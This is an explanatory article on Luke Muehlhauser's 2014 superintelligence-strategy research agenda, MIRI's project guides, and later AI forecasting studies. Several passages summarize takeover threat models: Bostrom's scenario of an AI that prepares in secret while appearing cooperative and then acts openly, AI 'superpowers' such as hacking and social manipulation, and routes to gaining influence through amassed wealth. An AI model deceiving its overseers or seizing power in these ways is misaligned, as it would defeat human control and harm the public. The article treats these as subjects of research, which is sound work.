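# Luke Muehlhauser's 2014 research agenda for superintelligence strategy

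## What the 2014 post asked researchers to study, and why

"How to study superintelligence strategy" is a list of research projects on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) that Luke Muehlhauser published on his personal website in July 2014. Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Strategy researchers look for broad courses of action that would make the arrival of advanced AI go well. They might ask whether faster computer chips make a good outcome less likely, while a technical researcher might try to prove that an AI program keeps its goals when it rewrites its own code.

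*MIRI posts its technical research agenda* reproduces MIRI's reason for worry, which rests on an analogy with human intelligence. Intelligence let people develop the tools and strategies they use to control their environment. A superintelligent system would probably develop tools that give it extraordinary power, and there is no reason to expect it to have human motives. Anyone who accepts this argument must settle practical questions years in advance, such as which technologies to speed up and whether to involve governments.

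The institute was founded in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until early 2013, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. Muehlhauser had led it for just over a year by January 2013 (MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter*, 2013) and still signed as executive director in June 2014 (*MIRI's June 2014 Newsletter*, 2014).

### From open questions to projects

Muehlhauser had published an earlier list of questions in 2012, as part of *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series he wrote for LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the future of AI. The series aimed to improve predictions about which way to nudge the future. The list appeared in an instalment dated 1 April and subtitled "Questions we want answered" (Muehlhauser, 2012). It has 25 numbered questions in no order of importance, and Muehlhauser invited readers to add more and to pick out the three to five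 that looked easiest to make progress on.

Some of the questions in *AI Risk & Opportunity* are very broad and give no indication of where to begin, such as "How hard is it to create Friendly AI?" (Friendly AI is MIRI's term for a stably self-improving AI with humane values). Others include a possible starting point. On predicting technology, *AI Risk & Opportunity* suggests going through old forecasts to see whether accurate ones came from people of a certain character or from certain settings. On governments, it points to Eric Drexler's dealings with the US government over molecular nanotechnology as a case that might hold lessons for AI researchers. Two entries, with notes by the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai, are about how to do strategy research. They cover how people in other fields answer strategy questions, and whether those who produce new strategic ideas should also evaluate them,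 since they may overrate their own.

Question 21 asked how valuable strategy work is compared with direct progress on the problem. A year later, MIRI made that judgment for its own budget. After several months of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. It still valued good strategic research highly, but found it "difficult to purchase" because very few people had both the knowledge and the analytic ability, and newcomers could hardly catch up when most of the existing analysis had never been written up clearly.

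The same document's second reason is academic reception. Strategic work on AI crosses disciplines, requires speculation, and depends on assumptions that many academics do not share, such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without accepting those assumptions. MIRI's example was a draft result that Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers commented on within hours of its appearing on the institute's blog. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* records the same argument from October 2013, along with the claim that technical problems attracted very able people who could then be persuaded to think about strategy too.

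"Difficult to purchase" covers both a shortage of people who can do original analysis and a shortage of written material, since much of what the insiders believed existed only in conversation and old mailing lists. The second shortage should deter outsiders less than it might seem to, because someone who collects data on past technological forecasts adds something others can check, whether or not a MIRI researcher had already reached a similar view in private. A list of self-contained studies suits that kind of contributor.

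### Why the work went to outsiders

MIRI described its plan for such a list in *2013 in review: strategic and expository research*, a self-assessment from February 2014. The list was meant for graduate students, many of whom were asking which papers they could write on superintelligence strategy, while experienced professors were not. Some of the students' advisors also said that finding good projects for students took up a lot of their time. MIRI therefore planned to publish short descriptions of research projects, probably after Bostrom's book came out that summer. The list appeared in July, the same month as the book, and by early November a reading group on the book was using it.

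Muehlhauser acknowledged in the review that a single study was likely to show little. He wrote that it might take ten doctoral theses' worth of work to get a 2:1 Bayesian update about one variable that matters for strategy. A 2:1 update means the evidence is twice as probable if one answer is true as it is if the rival answer is true, so a person who began at even odds would finish at about 67 per cent. That is little progress for so much work by most standards, and Muehlhauser's defence was simply that the stakes were so high that people had to accept the difficulty and try harder.

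The figure also partly explains why Muehlhauser turned to outsiders. MIRI's "stretch" fundraising target for 2014 was $1.7 million, most of it for mathematics. An in-depth analysis post took its staff between 10 and 60 hours, and an interview with an expert took only a few. Ten theses' worth of work was out of reach for an organization of that size, whereas universities already pay people to write theses.

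The review offers three precedents for students taking up such projects. Nick Beckstead had written a philosophy dissertation on the importance of shaping the far future, partly because of conversations with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. João Lourenço was writing one on moral enhancement, and Jeremy Miller was planning a thesis on universal measures of intelligence. All three had talked to people at FHI or MIRI, so they are better evidence that conversations draw students in than that a list found online by strangers would. A footnote describes a less encouraging case. "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a paper by the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, made possible a follow-up on the rate of algorithmic progress, but nobody took it on unprompted, and MIRI had to commission it from Katja Grace.

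By June, MIRI was moving away from strategy research, so the list reads a little like a handover note. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI said it would finish a few pending strategic projects and then leave most such work to FHI, and also to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute if those two hired researchers.

### Bostrom's case for analysis

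In the last chapter of *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in July 2014, Bostrom argues that analysis has especially high expected value when people are deeply uncertain, because it helps them aim everything they do afterwards. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson later quoted that passage in their own case for strategy research. Nobody knew then whether more of many important quantities would be better or worse.

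*Superintelligence 27* (2015), a post from the reading group, sets out Bostrom's reasoning on one example, computer hardware. Faster progress in hardware brings machine intelligence sooner and lets builders rely more on brute force, with less understanding of what they are building. It also leaves a larger "hardware overhang", a stock of machines on which new AI software could spread or speed up at once. Such a rapid takeoff leaves less time to respond, but it also raises the chance that one well-coordinated power ends up in charge, which Bostrom counts as an advantage. He concludes that faster hardware is probably bad on balance, at least from an impersonal point of view. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today may conclude the opposite, since advanced technology might save them from dying of old age.

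The conclusion also depends on Bostrom's disputed view that the danger of waiting in the present, pre-AI world is low compared with the danger of the transition. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections the same post reports, doubted this because of the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but no sign of any civilization spreading among them, so at least one step on the way from a star to such a civilization must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of humanity, a hostile superintelligence is a poor candidate for it, because an AI that colonized space would be as visible as its makers. Something else would have to destroy civilizations before they reached that stage, and slowing AI down would only prolong humanity's exposure to it. The argument relies on a contested way of reasoning from one's own existence, and I don't think either side's case is strong enough to justify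 stopping a chip factory.

Brain emulation raises the same kind of doubt. A whole brain emulation is a working software copy of a particular human brain. Bostrom thinks emulations would probably make the first transition to machine intelligence safer, but a second transition, from emulations to AI, would follow, and humanity has to survive both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going straight to AI carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster, while the emulation route carries a 10 per cent chance at the first transition and 15 per cent at the second. The chance of surviving both transitions is 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent, against 80 per cent for the direct route, so the emulation route is more dangerous overall even though each of its transitions is safer than going straight to AI. A funder of neuroscience who wants to reduce AI risk needs at least rough estimates of all three risks.

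### The studies on the list

Grace ran the reading group on LessWrong for MIRI, as *Superintelligence reading group* (2014) announced, and ended its posts with suggestions for further research. The items below come from those posts. Grace took the suggestions in *Superintelligence 8* (2014) "almost entirely" from Muehlhauser's list, without having looked into them further. The list also inspired some of the suggestions in *Superintelligence 27*, but Grace does not mark which.

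Two items concern measures of intelligence. In one, Muehlhauser asks for metrics for specific cognitive abilities and for general intelligence, building on work by Shane Legg and others. In the other, he asks about the construct validity of measures that are not modelled on humans, that is, whether such a measure captures one real trait. For example, he asks whether an agent can easily be good at predicting economies and bad at predicting astronomical events, and whether self-modifying agents in competition drift towards the same general kind of intelligence.

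The answers affect which warning signs evaluators should watch for. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI seize control, including hacking, social manipulation and technology research, and suggests that an AI strong in one could use it to acquire the rest. If abilities develop together, a single measure of general capability could serve as a warning. Otherwise, evaluators would have to test each ability separately, because a system with modest overall scores might still be dangerous in one respect.

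**Paths to influence.** A third item asks for scenario analysis of the concrete paths by which an AI could gain influence over world affairs. It links to *Project guide*, in which Grace and Muehlhauser warn that they have no strong reasons to think their suggested methods are the best. In Bostrom's four-stage scenario, researchers build a seed AI, the AI takes over the work of improving itself, it prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and then it acts openly.

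The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objected that more intelligence need not bring correspondingly more power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had produced no such gain. Cataloguing the mechanisms by which an AI could turn intelligence into power is one way to make progress on this question, because each mechanism can fail for its own reasons. Participants in the reading group considered an AI that trades shares. One thought it might gather a large part of the world's wealth and use that as leverage. Another answered that governments would close the stock markets first. Who is right affects whether the plan should include financial regulators or whether the money should go to computer security.

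**Forecasting.** *Superintelligence 27* suggests measuring hardware and software progress better, studying how far one can substitute for the other, and investigating when brain emulation is likely to arrive. Grace represents substitution with curves, each joining the combinations of hardware and software that perform equally well at a task such as the board game Go. A program with worse algorithms can stay on the same curve if it has more computing power. If a lot of substitution is possible, the falling price of computing is a useful guide to when AI will reach a given level, and a rich developer can make up for missing ideas by buying more computing power. Otherwise, the timing depends on insights that can't be predicted from computing prices. Knowing how much substitution is possible would help a donor choose between long-term research and hurried preparation.

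The post also asked how much of humanity's "cosmic endowment", the matter and energy that a spacefaring civilization could eventually use, advanced AI could put to productive use. Bostrom's lower estimate is about 10^85 computational operations, enough for 10^58 emulated human lives. As follow-ups, the post suggested measuring the distribution of large particles between stars and galaxies more precisely, and studying how well different methods of very long-term energy storage scale up.

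The size of the endowment matters to anyone weighing the far future against the needs of people alive today. Of all these studies, this one probably has the clearest method but would have the least effect on any decision. It seems unlikely to change many minds, because even if the estimate turned out to be a billion times too high, 10^49 lives would remain, and anyone who found the original number decisive would still be persuaded by the smaller one.

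### History, institutions and human enhancement

The work that led up to the list is the best guide to Muehlhauser's thinking on questions about people and governments. The 2012 questions include how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race and how safety researchers should deal with governments and corporations. In 2013 Muehlhauser published initial findings on how effectively people can plan for future decades and how well policy-makers will handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like competence. In its review of that year, MIRI described both pieces of work as small steps towards testing its own assumptions.

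Researchers can study planning for future decades through case studies of historical events that resemble some part of the AI problem. *Can we know what to do about AI?* collected candidates, including Svante Arrhenius's prediction of human-caused climate change in 1896, Leo Szilard's attempts around 1935 to keep a patent on the atomic bomb secret from Germany, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, at which biologists drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA. Early work on AI is a reasonable bet if people who acted decades ahead of a danger often did some good. If their efforts were mostly misdirected, it might be better to save the money and wait until the problem is clearer.

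The question about policy-makers concerns civilizational competence, or how well societies and their leaders handle large, unfamiliar problems. A low estimate favours technical solutions that a few careful developers could adopt without much help from the state, while a high one favours briefing officials early and perhaps a treaty. The reading group argued about this. One member recalled the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control, which the Soviet Union refused because it expected to be outvoted. Another feared that governments which grasped the power of AI, but not the difficulty of making it safe, would start a race. A third thought the objection that regulation is hard was incomplete, because the alternative, developing a safe, narrow form of AI before anyone else built a powerful one, was also hard.

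Human enhancement is relevant as a possible way to improve the people who make these decisions. MIRI's 2013 output includes a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom on selecting embryos for cognitive ability, and a short analysis by Muehlhauser of how intelligence amplification bears on Friendly AI. Children selected as embryos would need decades to become researchers, so the value of the method depends on how far off advanced AI is. Greater ability would also help both the people who build AI and those who try to make it safe, so a funder would need some reason to expect the safety researchers to gain more. Moral enhancement, Lourenço's subject, is an attempt to address this problem by changing what people care about.

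## How to turn a strategic question into a study

A student who chose a question from the 2014 list still had to decide what to measure, whom to consult and which journal might publish the result. For at least two questions, Muehlhauser co-wrote a short project guide with suggestions on all three. Grace and Muehlhauser wrote the one on how an AI could gain influence over world affairs. House and Muehlhauser wrote *How IQ predicts metacognition and philosophical success*, which bears on whether raising human intelligence would help people make AI safe. In both guides, the authors caution that their methods may not be the best and expect researchers to change some of them.

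### The parts of a guide

Each guide starts with a summary that sets the scope of the project. Grace and Muehlhauser limit theirs to an AI that can outperform humans in any cognitive job, so a researcher who follows them can leave aside whether anyone will build such a system and what weaker ones might do. The next part describes a suitable researcher. The influence project suits someone who knows a wide range of methods in computer science and robotics. One of the IQ project's two studies requires testing human participants, so a philosophy student without access to a psychology laboratory would have to find a collaborator or do only the other study.

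A part on strategic usefulness comes before the method. Here the researcher has to connect the result to a decision it could change, and anyone who can't has probably picked a question that is merely interesting. The method follows in a few numbered steps. The agenda also lists past studies to imitate and names a person to ask for advice. For the influence project that person is Bostrom, and for the IQ project it is the psychologist Keith Stanovich, whose theory the project tests. Finally, the agenda suggests journals and explains why their editors might be interested, so the researcher has to choose an audience while there is still time to change the design.

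A question without a guide leaves the student much more to work out. In *SRG 4*, a post from the October 2014 meetings of the reading group on Bostrom's book, Grace suggests looking for a way to track the growing "intelligence" of groups of people, and wonders whether gross domestic product (GDP) would work. A student who pursued the idea would have to realize without help that GDP also rises when a population grows or a country discovers oil, and would have no hint of who might publish the result.

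### Collecting and screening scenarios

Grace and Muehlhauser's method has five steps. First, the researcher gathers ideas from replies to a request on LessWrong, people who have thought about the subject, fiction about AI, and private reflection. Second, the researcher investigates how plausible each idea is and works out some of its details. The third step is to check for anything dangerous to publish. Fourth, the researcher organizes the remaining ideas and writes an academic-style summary of each scenario, modeled on an earlier paper by Bostrom on existential risks. The last step is to discuss any general lessons.

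Most of the difficulty is in judging plausibility, which Grace and Muehlhauser cover in one line. Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen. If a scenario requires five events in sequence, each with an 80 per cent chance given the earlier ones, its overall chance is only 33 per cent. Adding a sixth such event lowers it to 26 per cent.

Concrete scenarios are meant to show where surveillance or better security could help, and to persuade people to take AI risk more seriously. These aims can conflict. Someone trying to persuade will keep the most vivid scenario, but someone planning defences should care more about a step that many dull scenarios share, because blocking it would stop all of them. The suggested sources favour vivid scenarios, since novelists choose plots for drama. One remedy would be to show each scenario to a specialist in the relevant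 field and ask which step is most likely to fail.

**Publication hazards.** Grace and Muehlhauser give the example of a hazardous idea that is destructive, is not obvious, and would work without a superintelligence. An attacker learns nothing new from an obvious idea, and no human can carry out an idea that requires a superintelligence, which leaves a narrow class of ideas that would help a malicious person now.

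This check is hard to apply well. An idea that seems obscure to a computer scientist may be common knowledge among biologists, and vice versa. Feasibility also changes with time. Something that needed a superintelligence in 2014 might need only a good laboratory and ordinary AI tools some years later, and publication can't be undone. The check also comes third, after the researcher has discussed the ideas with others and worked out details, so they may already have emailed a dangerous idea to several people. It would be safer to repeat the check at every stage, starting before the first email.

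Screening has a drawback too, because it removes the weaknesses that people could exploit today, which are the ones defenders can act on soonest. Grace and Muehlhauser's models for the project include a note by the computer scientist Butler Lampson on the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on. They credit Lampson with identifying the problem a couple of decades before anyone detected an abuse of it. The weakness was not obvious and exploiting it did not require superintelligence, so Lampson's note passes the check only if leaking data does not count as destructive. Yet publishing it early gave defenders a long head start. For more dangerous weaknesses, a researcher could privately tell the people able to fix them, as computer security researchers often do, and leave them out of the paper.

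### From human enhancement to a correlation

House and Muehlhauser start by asking whether a large increase in human intelligence would improve the odds of getting Friendly AI. Their example of how to achieve such an increase is iterated embryo selection, a proposed technique that would fit many rounds of genetic selection into a single generation. Enhancement would also help the people building AGI, so a general speed-up may not be enough. If AGI is 30 years of work away and Friendly AI is 40, doubling the speed of both shortens these to 15 and 20 years, and the unsafe system still comes first. For Friendly AI to come first, the speed-up factor for Friendly AI research would have to be more than a third larger than the factor for AGI research.

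House and Muehlhauser approach cognitive enhancement through two traits that safety research seems to need: metacognition (the ability to examine and correct one's own thinking) and success in philosophy. They think Friendly AI demands more philosophical success than, say, nuclear security or climate change. If people with high IQs tend to have both traits, there is somewhat less reason to worry that enhancement might mostly speed up AGI. A researcher can therefore start by finding out how strongly IQ predicts the two traits among people alive today.

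The metacognition half of the project tests a theory. Stanovich distinguishes the algorithmic mind, roughly the processing capacity that IQ tests measure, from the reflective mind, which includes a person's goals and habits of thought, such as a readiness to look for evidence against one's own view. The researcher reads Stanovich's *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, finds some tests on which a high IQ should help and others on which it should not, asks Stanovich which have not yet been done, and gives those to participants. This is the better half of the project because the results can count against the theory. If people with high IQs also do well on tests where Stanovich predicts no advantage, enhancement looks more promising.

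House and Muehlhauser are especially interested in people with extremely high IQs, but a small study of such people could easily miss a real relationship between IQ and metacognition. If IQ and a metacognition score both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5 in the general population, they correlate at only about 0.19 among people with IQs above 130 (about one person in 44). Each extra IQ point still brings the same average gain, but IQ varies so little within this group that other influences explain a larger share of the differences in score. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs about 30 participants. Detecting a correlation of 0.19 takes over 200. Many people in this group would also get top marks on ordinary tests, which would hide the differences between them.

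Differences in ability still seem to matter at that level. In *SRG 4*, Grace mentions a finding by Robertson and colleagues that cognitive performance predicts differences in later occupational outcomes even among students in the top 1 per cent for quantitative ability. But if anything, this is evidence about the AGI side of the comparison, for which House and Muehlhauser propose no measurement.

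Grace's version of the question is broader. It covers how much better a person with an IQ of 150 is at programming or genetics research than a person with an IQ of 120, and how IQ relates to philosophical ability, reflectiveness and avoiding catastrophic errors. The relationship between IQ and catastrophic errors also bears on one participant's objection, in the discussion below the post, that smarter people can come up with more dangerous ideas. A study that gave the same people programming problems and metacognition tests could directly compare how much performance on each rises with IQ. A funder of enhancement needs that comparison more than either result alone.

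### Which philosophical positions are correct?

Measuring philosophical success requires deciding which answers count as right. House and Muehlhauser tell the researcher to assume some of them. They suggest atheism, with a question mark, and note that 72.8 per cent of respondents held it in the PhilPapers Surveys, David Bourget and David Chalmers's poll of philosophers. The researcher would then look for a correlation between holding the chosen positions and measured IQ.

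A majority is good evidence only when people in the group are more likely to be right than wrong and reach their views separately. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time, yet both groups split roughly 60 to 40. The survey would likewise show 73 per cent whether that share of the profession had found the truth or shared a mistake. Physicists can often settle which is the case by experiment, but nobody has a similar test for the existence of God. Philosophers' views are also not fully independent, because they read the same books and teach one another, and devout students may choose theology over philosophy.

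A correlation between IQ and atheism could also arise because people with high IQs tend to spend longer in education and may pick up opinions that are common in universities. In that case, the study would have measured agreement with academics. The earlier surveys that House and Muehlhauser offer as models have similar weaknesses. One asked leading scientists about God, but leading scientists differ from other people in training and social circle as well as in IQ. Another asked members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, about paranormal beliefs, but most people who qualify for Mensa never join, so its members may not be typical of people with high IQs.

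Even a perfect list of settled positions would test the wrong skill, because Friendly AI researchers face problems that nobody has solved. Puzzles with provable answers that experts often get wrong at first would be a closer match. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant must decide whether to switch doors after the host, who knows where the prize is, has opened a losing one. Switching is right, but many mathematicians initially refused to believe it. A researcher could record how often people find the right answer to such puzzles and how readily they give up a wrong one when they see a proof. Although the results would be weak evidence about judgement in ethics, which Friendly AI also requires, the researcher would know which answers were correct.

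### From a correlation to an intervention

Both studies describe people as they are, whereas embryo selection would change them. People with high IQs today have often had healthy childhoods and good schooling, either of which might be what makes them reflective, and embryo selection provides neither. The enhanced people might also have IQs far outside the range in the data. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thinks genetic technologies could produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

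Past rises in intelligence would be a closer comparison. Average IQ scores went up by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Participants in the *SRG 4* discussion suggested several causes, including better nutrition, smaller families and less exposure to lead. One estimated that the fall in lead exposure had added perhaps 5 points between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, and another estimated that treating iodine deficiency added 3 or 4 points on average.

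A researcher could study an actual intervention by checking whether adults who received extra iodine as children do better on tests of metacognition than similar adults who didn't get it, but this would be expensive. A gain of 4 IQ points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If half of that carried over to metacognition, the study would need nearly 900 people in each group, while the simple correlation would need about 30 in all for the same chance of detecting the effect. The result might still not hold for embryo selection, which acts on genes and could produce much larger gains.

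### Leaving out the motive

House and Muehlhauser expect psychology journals to have no interest in how intelligence enhancement affects Friendly AI, and they say this motive "need not appear in the paper". IQ and metacognition are routine subjects in psychology, and House and Muehlhauser list ten journals that have published Stanovich's work. A researcher on the influence project can't leave out the AI motive, because the power of AI is the whole subject. For that project, Grace and Muehlhauser name five journals, including *Minds and Machines* and *AI & Society*, and warn that the range is narrow.

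Muehlhauser had already tried a more conventional framing for AI safety itself. *01-21-2014 conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy* (Steinhardt and Muehlhauser, 2014) discusses why MIRI found it hard to engage other researchers. Steinhardt thought differences in culture and communication were perhaps a bigger obstacle than the number of unfamiliar steps in the argument. His own case for safety would start from the harm that badly engineered systems do and people's growing reliance on autonomous ones, and conclude that someone must work out how to avoid unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser had drafted a similar argument, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people were not excited about the framing.

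The advice to omit the motive makes sense for a student who needs publications in a recognized field, and an unusual motive doesn't make a result about IQ and metacognition any less true. But writing for a journal can weaken the study's design. A referee at a psychology journal may ask for a larger and more typical sample, and has no reason to ask for people with extremely high IQs or for a comparison with programming skill. If the student designs the study to suit the referee, the paper may be good psychology but fail to help answer the question about enhancement. The journal can also influence the choice of philosophical position. House and Muehlhauser mention that a study of the trolley problem, the dilemma over whether to sacrifice one person to save several, could go to *The Journal of Ethics*. But philosophers disagree about the answer, so it is a poor test of who is good at philosophy.

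A student could guard against this by writing down, before collecting any data, which results would make enhancement look better or worse for AI safety, and later publishing that as a separate note. The note would also help strategy researchers find the paper, since its title and abstract wouldn't mention AI.

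## What later forecasting and historical studies found

Researchers have since collected evidence on many of the questions in the 2014 list, though seldom in response to it. Some of the most useful studies are older than the list. Grace and Muehlhauser carried out several of the later ones.

### What experts expect

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran an expert survey in 2012 and 2013, and Bostrom used the results in *Superintelligence*. They wrote to 549 people, including the hundred most-cited authors in AI and the participants in two conferences, and 170 replied. Each gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. These medians are a poor guide to what the whole field thought, because only 29 of the hundred most-cited authors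 took part and people who attend a conference on general AI may be unusually inclined to believe in it.

In October 2023, AI Impacts, the research group that Grace went on to lead, ran a much larger survey. It received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those contacted. In aggregate, they gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2116. The two dates should be close, because occupations are made up of tasks, but they are 69 years apart. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the group's previous survey, in 2022. A donor could use these answers to justify either hurried preparation or long-term research.

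Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, avoided part of this problem by asking mostly about events that can be checked later. Their panel (LEAP) has 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organizations. Members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, answer the same questions. Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser went to work after MIRI, helped fund LEAP, but the panel did not grow out of the 2014 list.

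The experts disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. On average, the experts gave a 23 per cent chance that the world at the end of 2030 would look most like a "rapid progress" scenario, in which AI can surpass the best human minds. They gave a 28 per cent chance to a scenario in which AI is still only a capable assistant.

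### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for solving each. By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved one. LEAP's organizers then asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the remaining six by each of three dates. The median answers come from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The last column gives the Brier score each median would receive if the event happened in time. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

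| Deadline (end of year) | Median expert's probability | Brier score if it happens in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 |

It took about a year. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presented an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof working with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step,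 and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers.

The panel might seem right if judged only on its 60 per cent forecast for 2040, but the same event makes its 10 per cent forecast for 2027 look poor. If that 10 per cent is spread evenly over the months to the end of 2027, it implies only a 4 or 5 per cent chance that AI would get there by September 2026.

A single surprise of this size should still change a reader's mind somewhat. Suppose a reader at first thought the right figure for 2027 was equally likely to be 10 per cent or 50 per cent. The proofs are five times as probable if the right figure was 50 per cent, so the reader should now be about 83 per cent confident in that figure. This is a bigger update than the 2:1 that Muehlhauser thought might take ten doctoral theses, and the reader only had to wait a year for it.

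But the calculation assumes that the reader chose the question before knowing the answer. When a panel forecasts many events, some improbable ones will happen even if every forecast is sound. With thirty independent events at 10 per cent each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 96 per cent. One early success therefore can't show that the panel is badly calibrated. Showing that would require its scores on all its questions, including those that received no attention.

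Other results support the same conclusion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs LEAP, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. Its later report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but on four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

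In spring 2026, the median forecast among LEAP's experts was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed. One unexpectedly fast trend could have caused all of these misses, so they are not independent. They also concern what AI can do in tests, and a panel that underestimates progress in mathematics may still accurately predict, or even overestimate, how quickly hospitals and offices adopt AI.

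The LEAP experts' written explanations are more informative here than their scores. Some were right to give low probabilities but mistaken in their reason, which was that current AI could not produce deep conceptual breakthroughs. Others pointed to the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. They thought this made the early dates almost impossible whatever AI could do.

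The second group may still score well, because the question resolves as "yes" only on credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute. If AI assisted, a majority of five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original, important and unlikely to have come about without it. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". The institute also expects the proof to be arduous for humans to understand, and defends the "unhurried nature" of its evaluation. The question doesn't require an award, so LEAP's organizers could accept an earlier statement. If they wait and the institute takes long enough, a forecaster who gave 2 per cent for 2027 could earn an almost perfect score despite having been wrong about the mathematics. Separate questions about the proof and its recognition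 would have avoided this.

Some of the optimists were also lucky. Many cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving a problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it about twenty months after the remark.

### Track records of older forecasts

A broader 2012 review by the Tauri Group, an American analysis firm, also predates the list. The firm collected more than 1,000 technology forecasts from published documents and checked them against events. Forecasts that extended a measured trend were more accurate than those from other methods, including expert judgement. Collecting forecasts in bulk also makes reviewers less likely to consider only the famous ones. But they can score only precise forecasts, and much of what people have said about human-level AI is too vague to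 check.

In his 2012 questions, Muehlhauser had suggested reviewing old forecasts, and he did some of this himself at Open Philanthropy. In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), he concluded that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later writers often exaggerate it. After about 1973, few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, commercial programs for narrow tasks. This history weakens a popular argument that AI forecasts should be ignored because experts have predicted human-level machines every decade and have always been wrong.

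About 70 per cent of the forecasts Muehlhauser plotted came from three sources: the first generation of AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a set of interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. People who read and talk to one another influence each other's forecasts, so the sample contains far fewer independent opinions than forecasts.

In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too imprecise to judge, few came with probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare them with. This was a disappointing answer to a central question on the list, because most strategy for superintelligence depends on such forecasts. A panel such as LEAP avoids the first two problems by stating probabilities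 and writing down rules for resolution, so later researchers will be able to score its forecasts.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), the follow-up that MIRI had to commission, examined areas such as factoring large numbers, playing chess and Go, and simulating physics. It found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much improvement as better hardware. If hardware doubles in power every eighteen months, better algorithms improve performance by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 a year.

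Anson Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put scores from many tests on a common scale and estimated that the algorithmic efficiency of AI models rises about sixfold a year. The study answers a question on Muehlhauser's list, although the list did not prompt it. Its estimate differs from Grace's partly because Grace looked at mature problems with exact definitions, whereas Ho and colleagues measured a young field with enormous investment. Developers also tune their models to popular tests, so the newer figure may overstate progress on work that no test covers.

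More recent evidence suggests that the pace has not slowed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, used OpenAI's data to study pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Extra computing power also lowers loss, so this figure does not replace the sixfold estimate.

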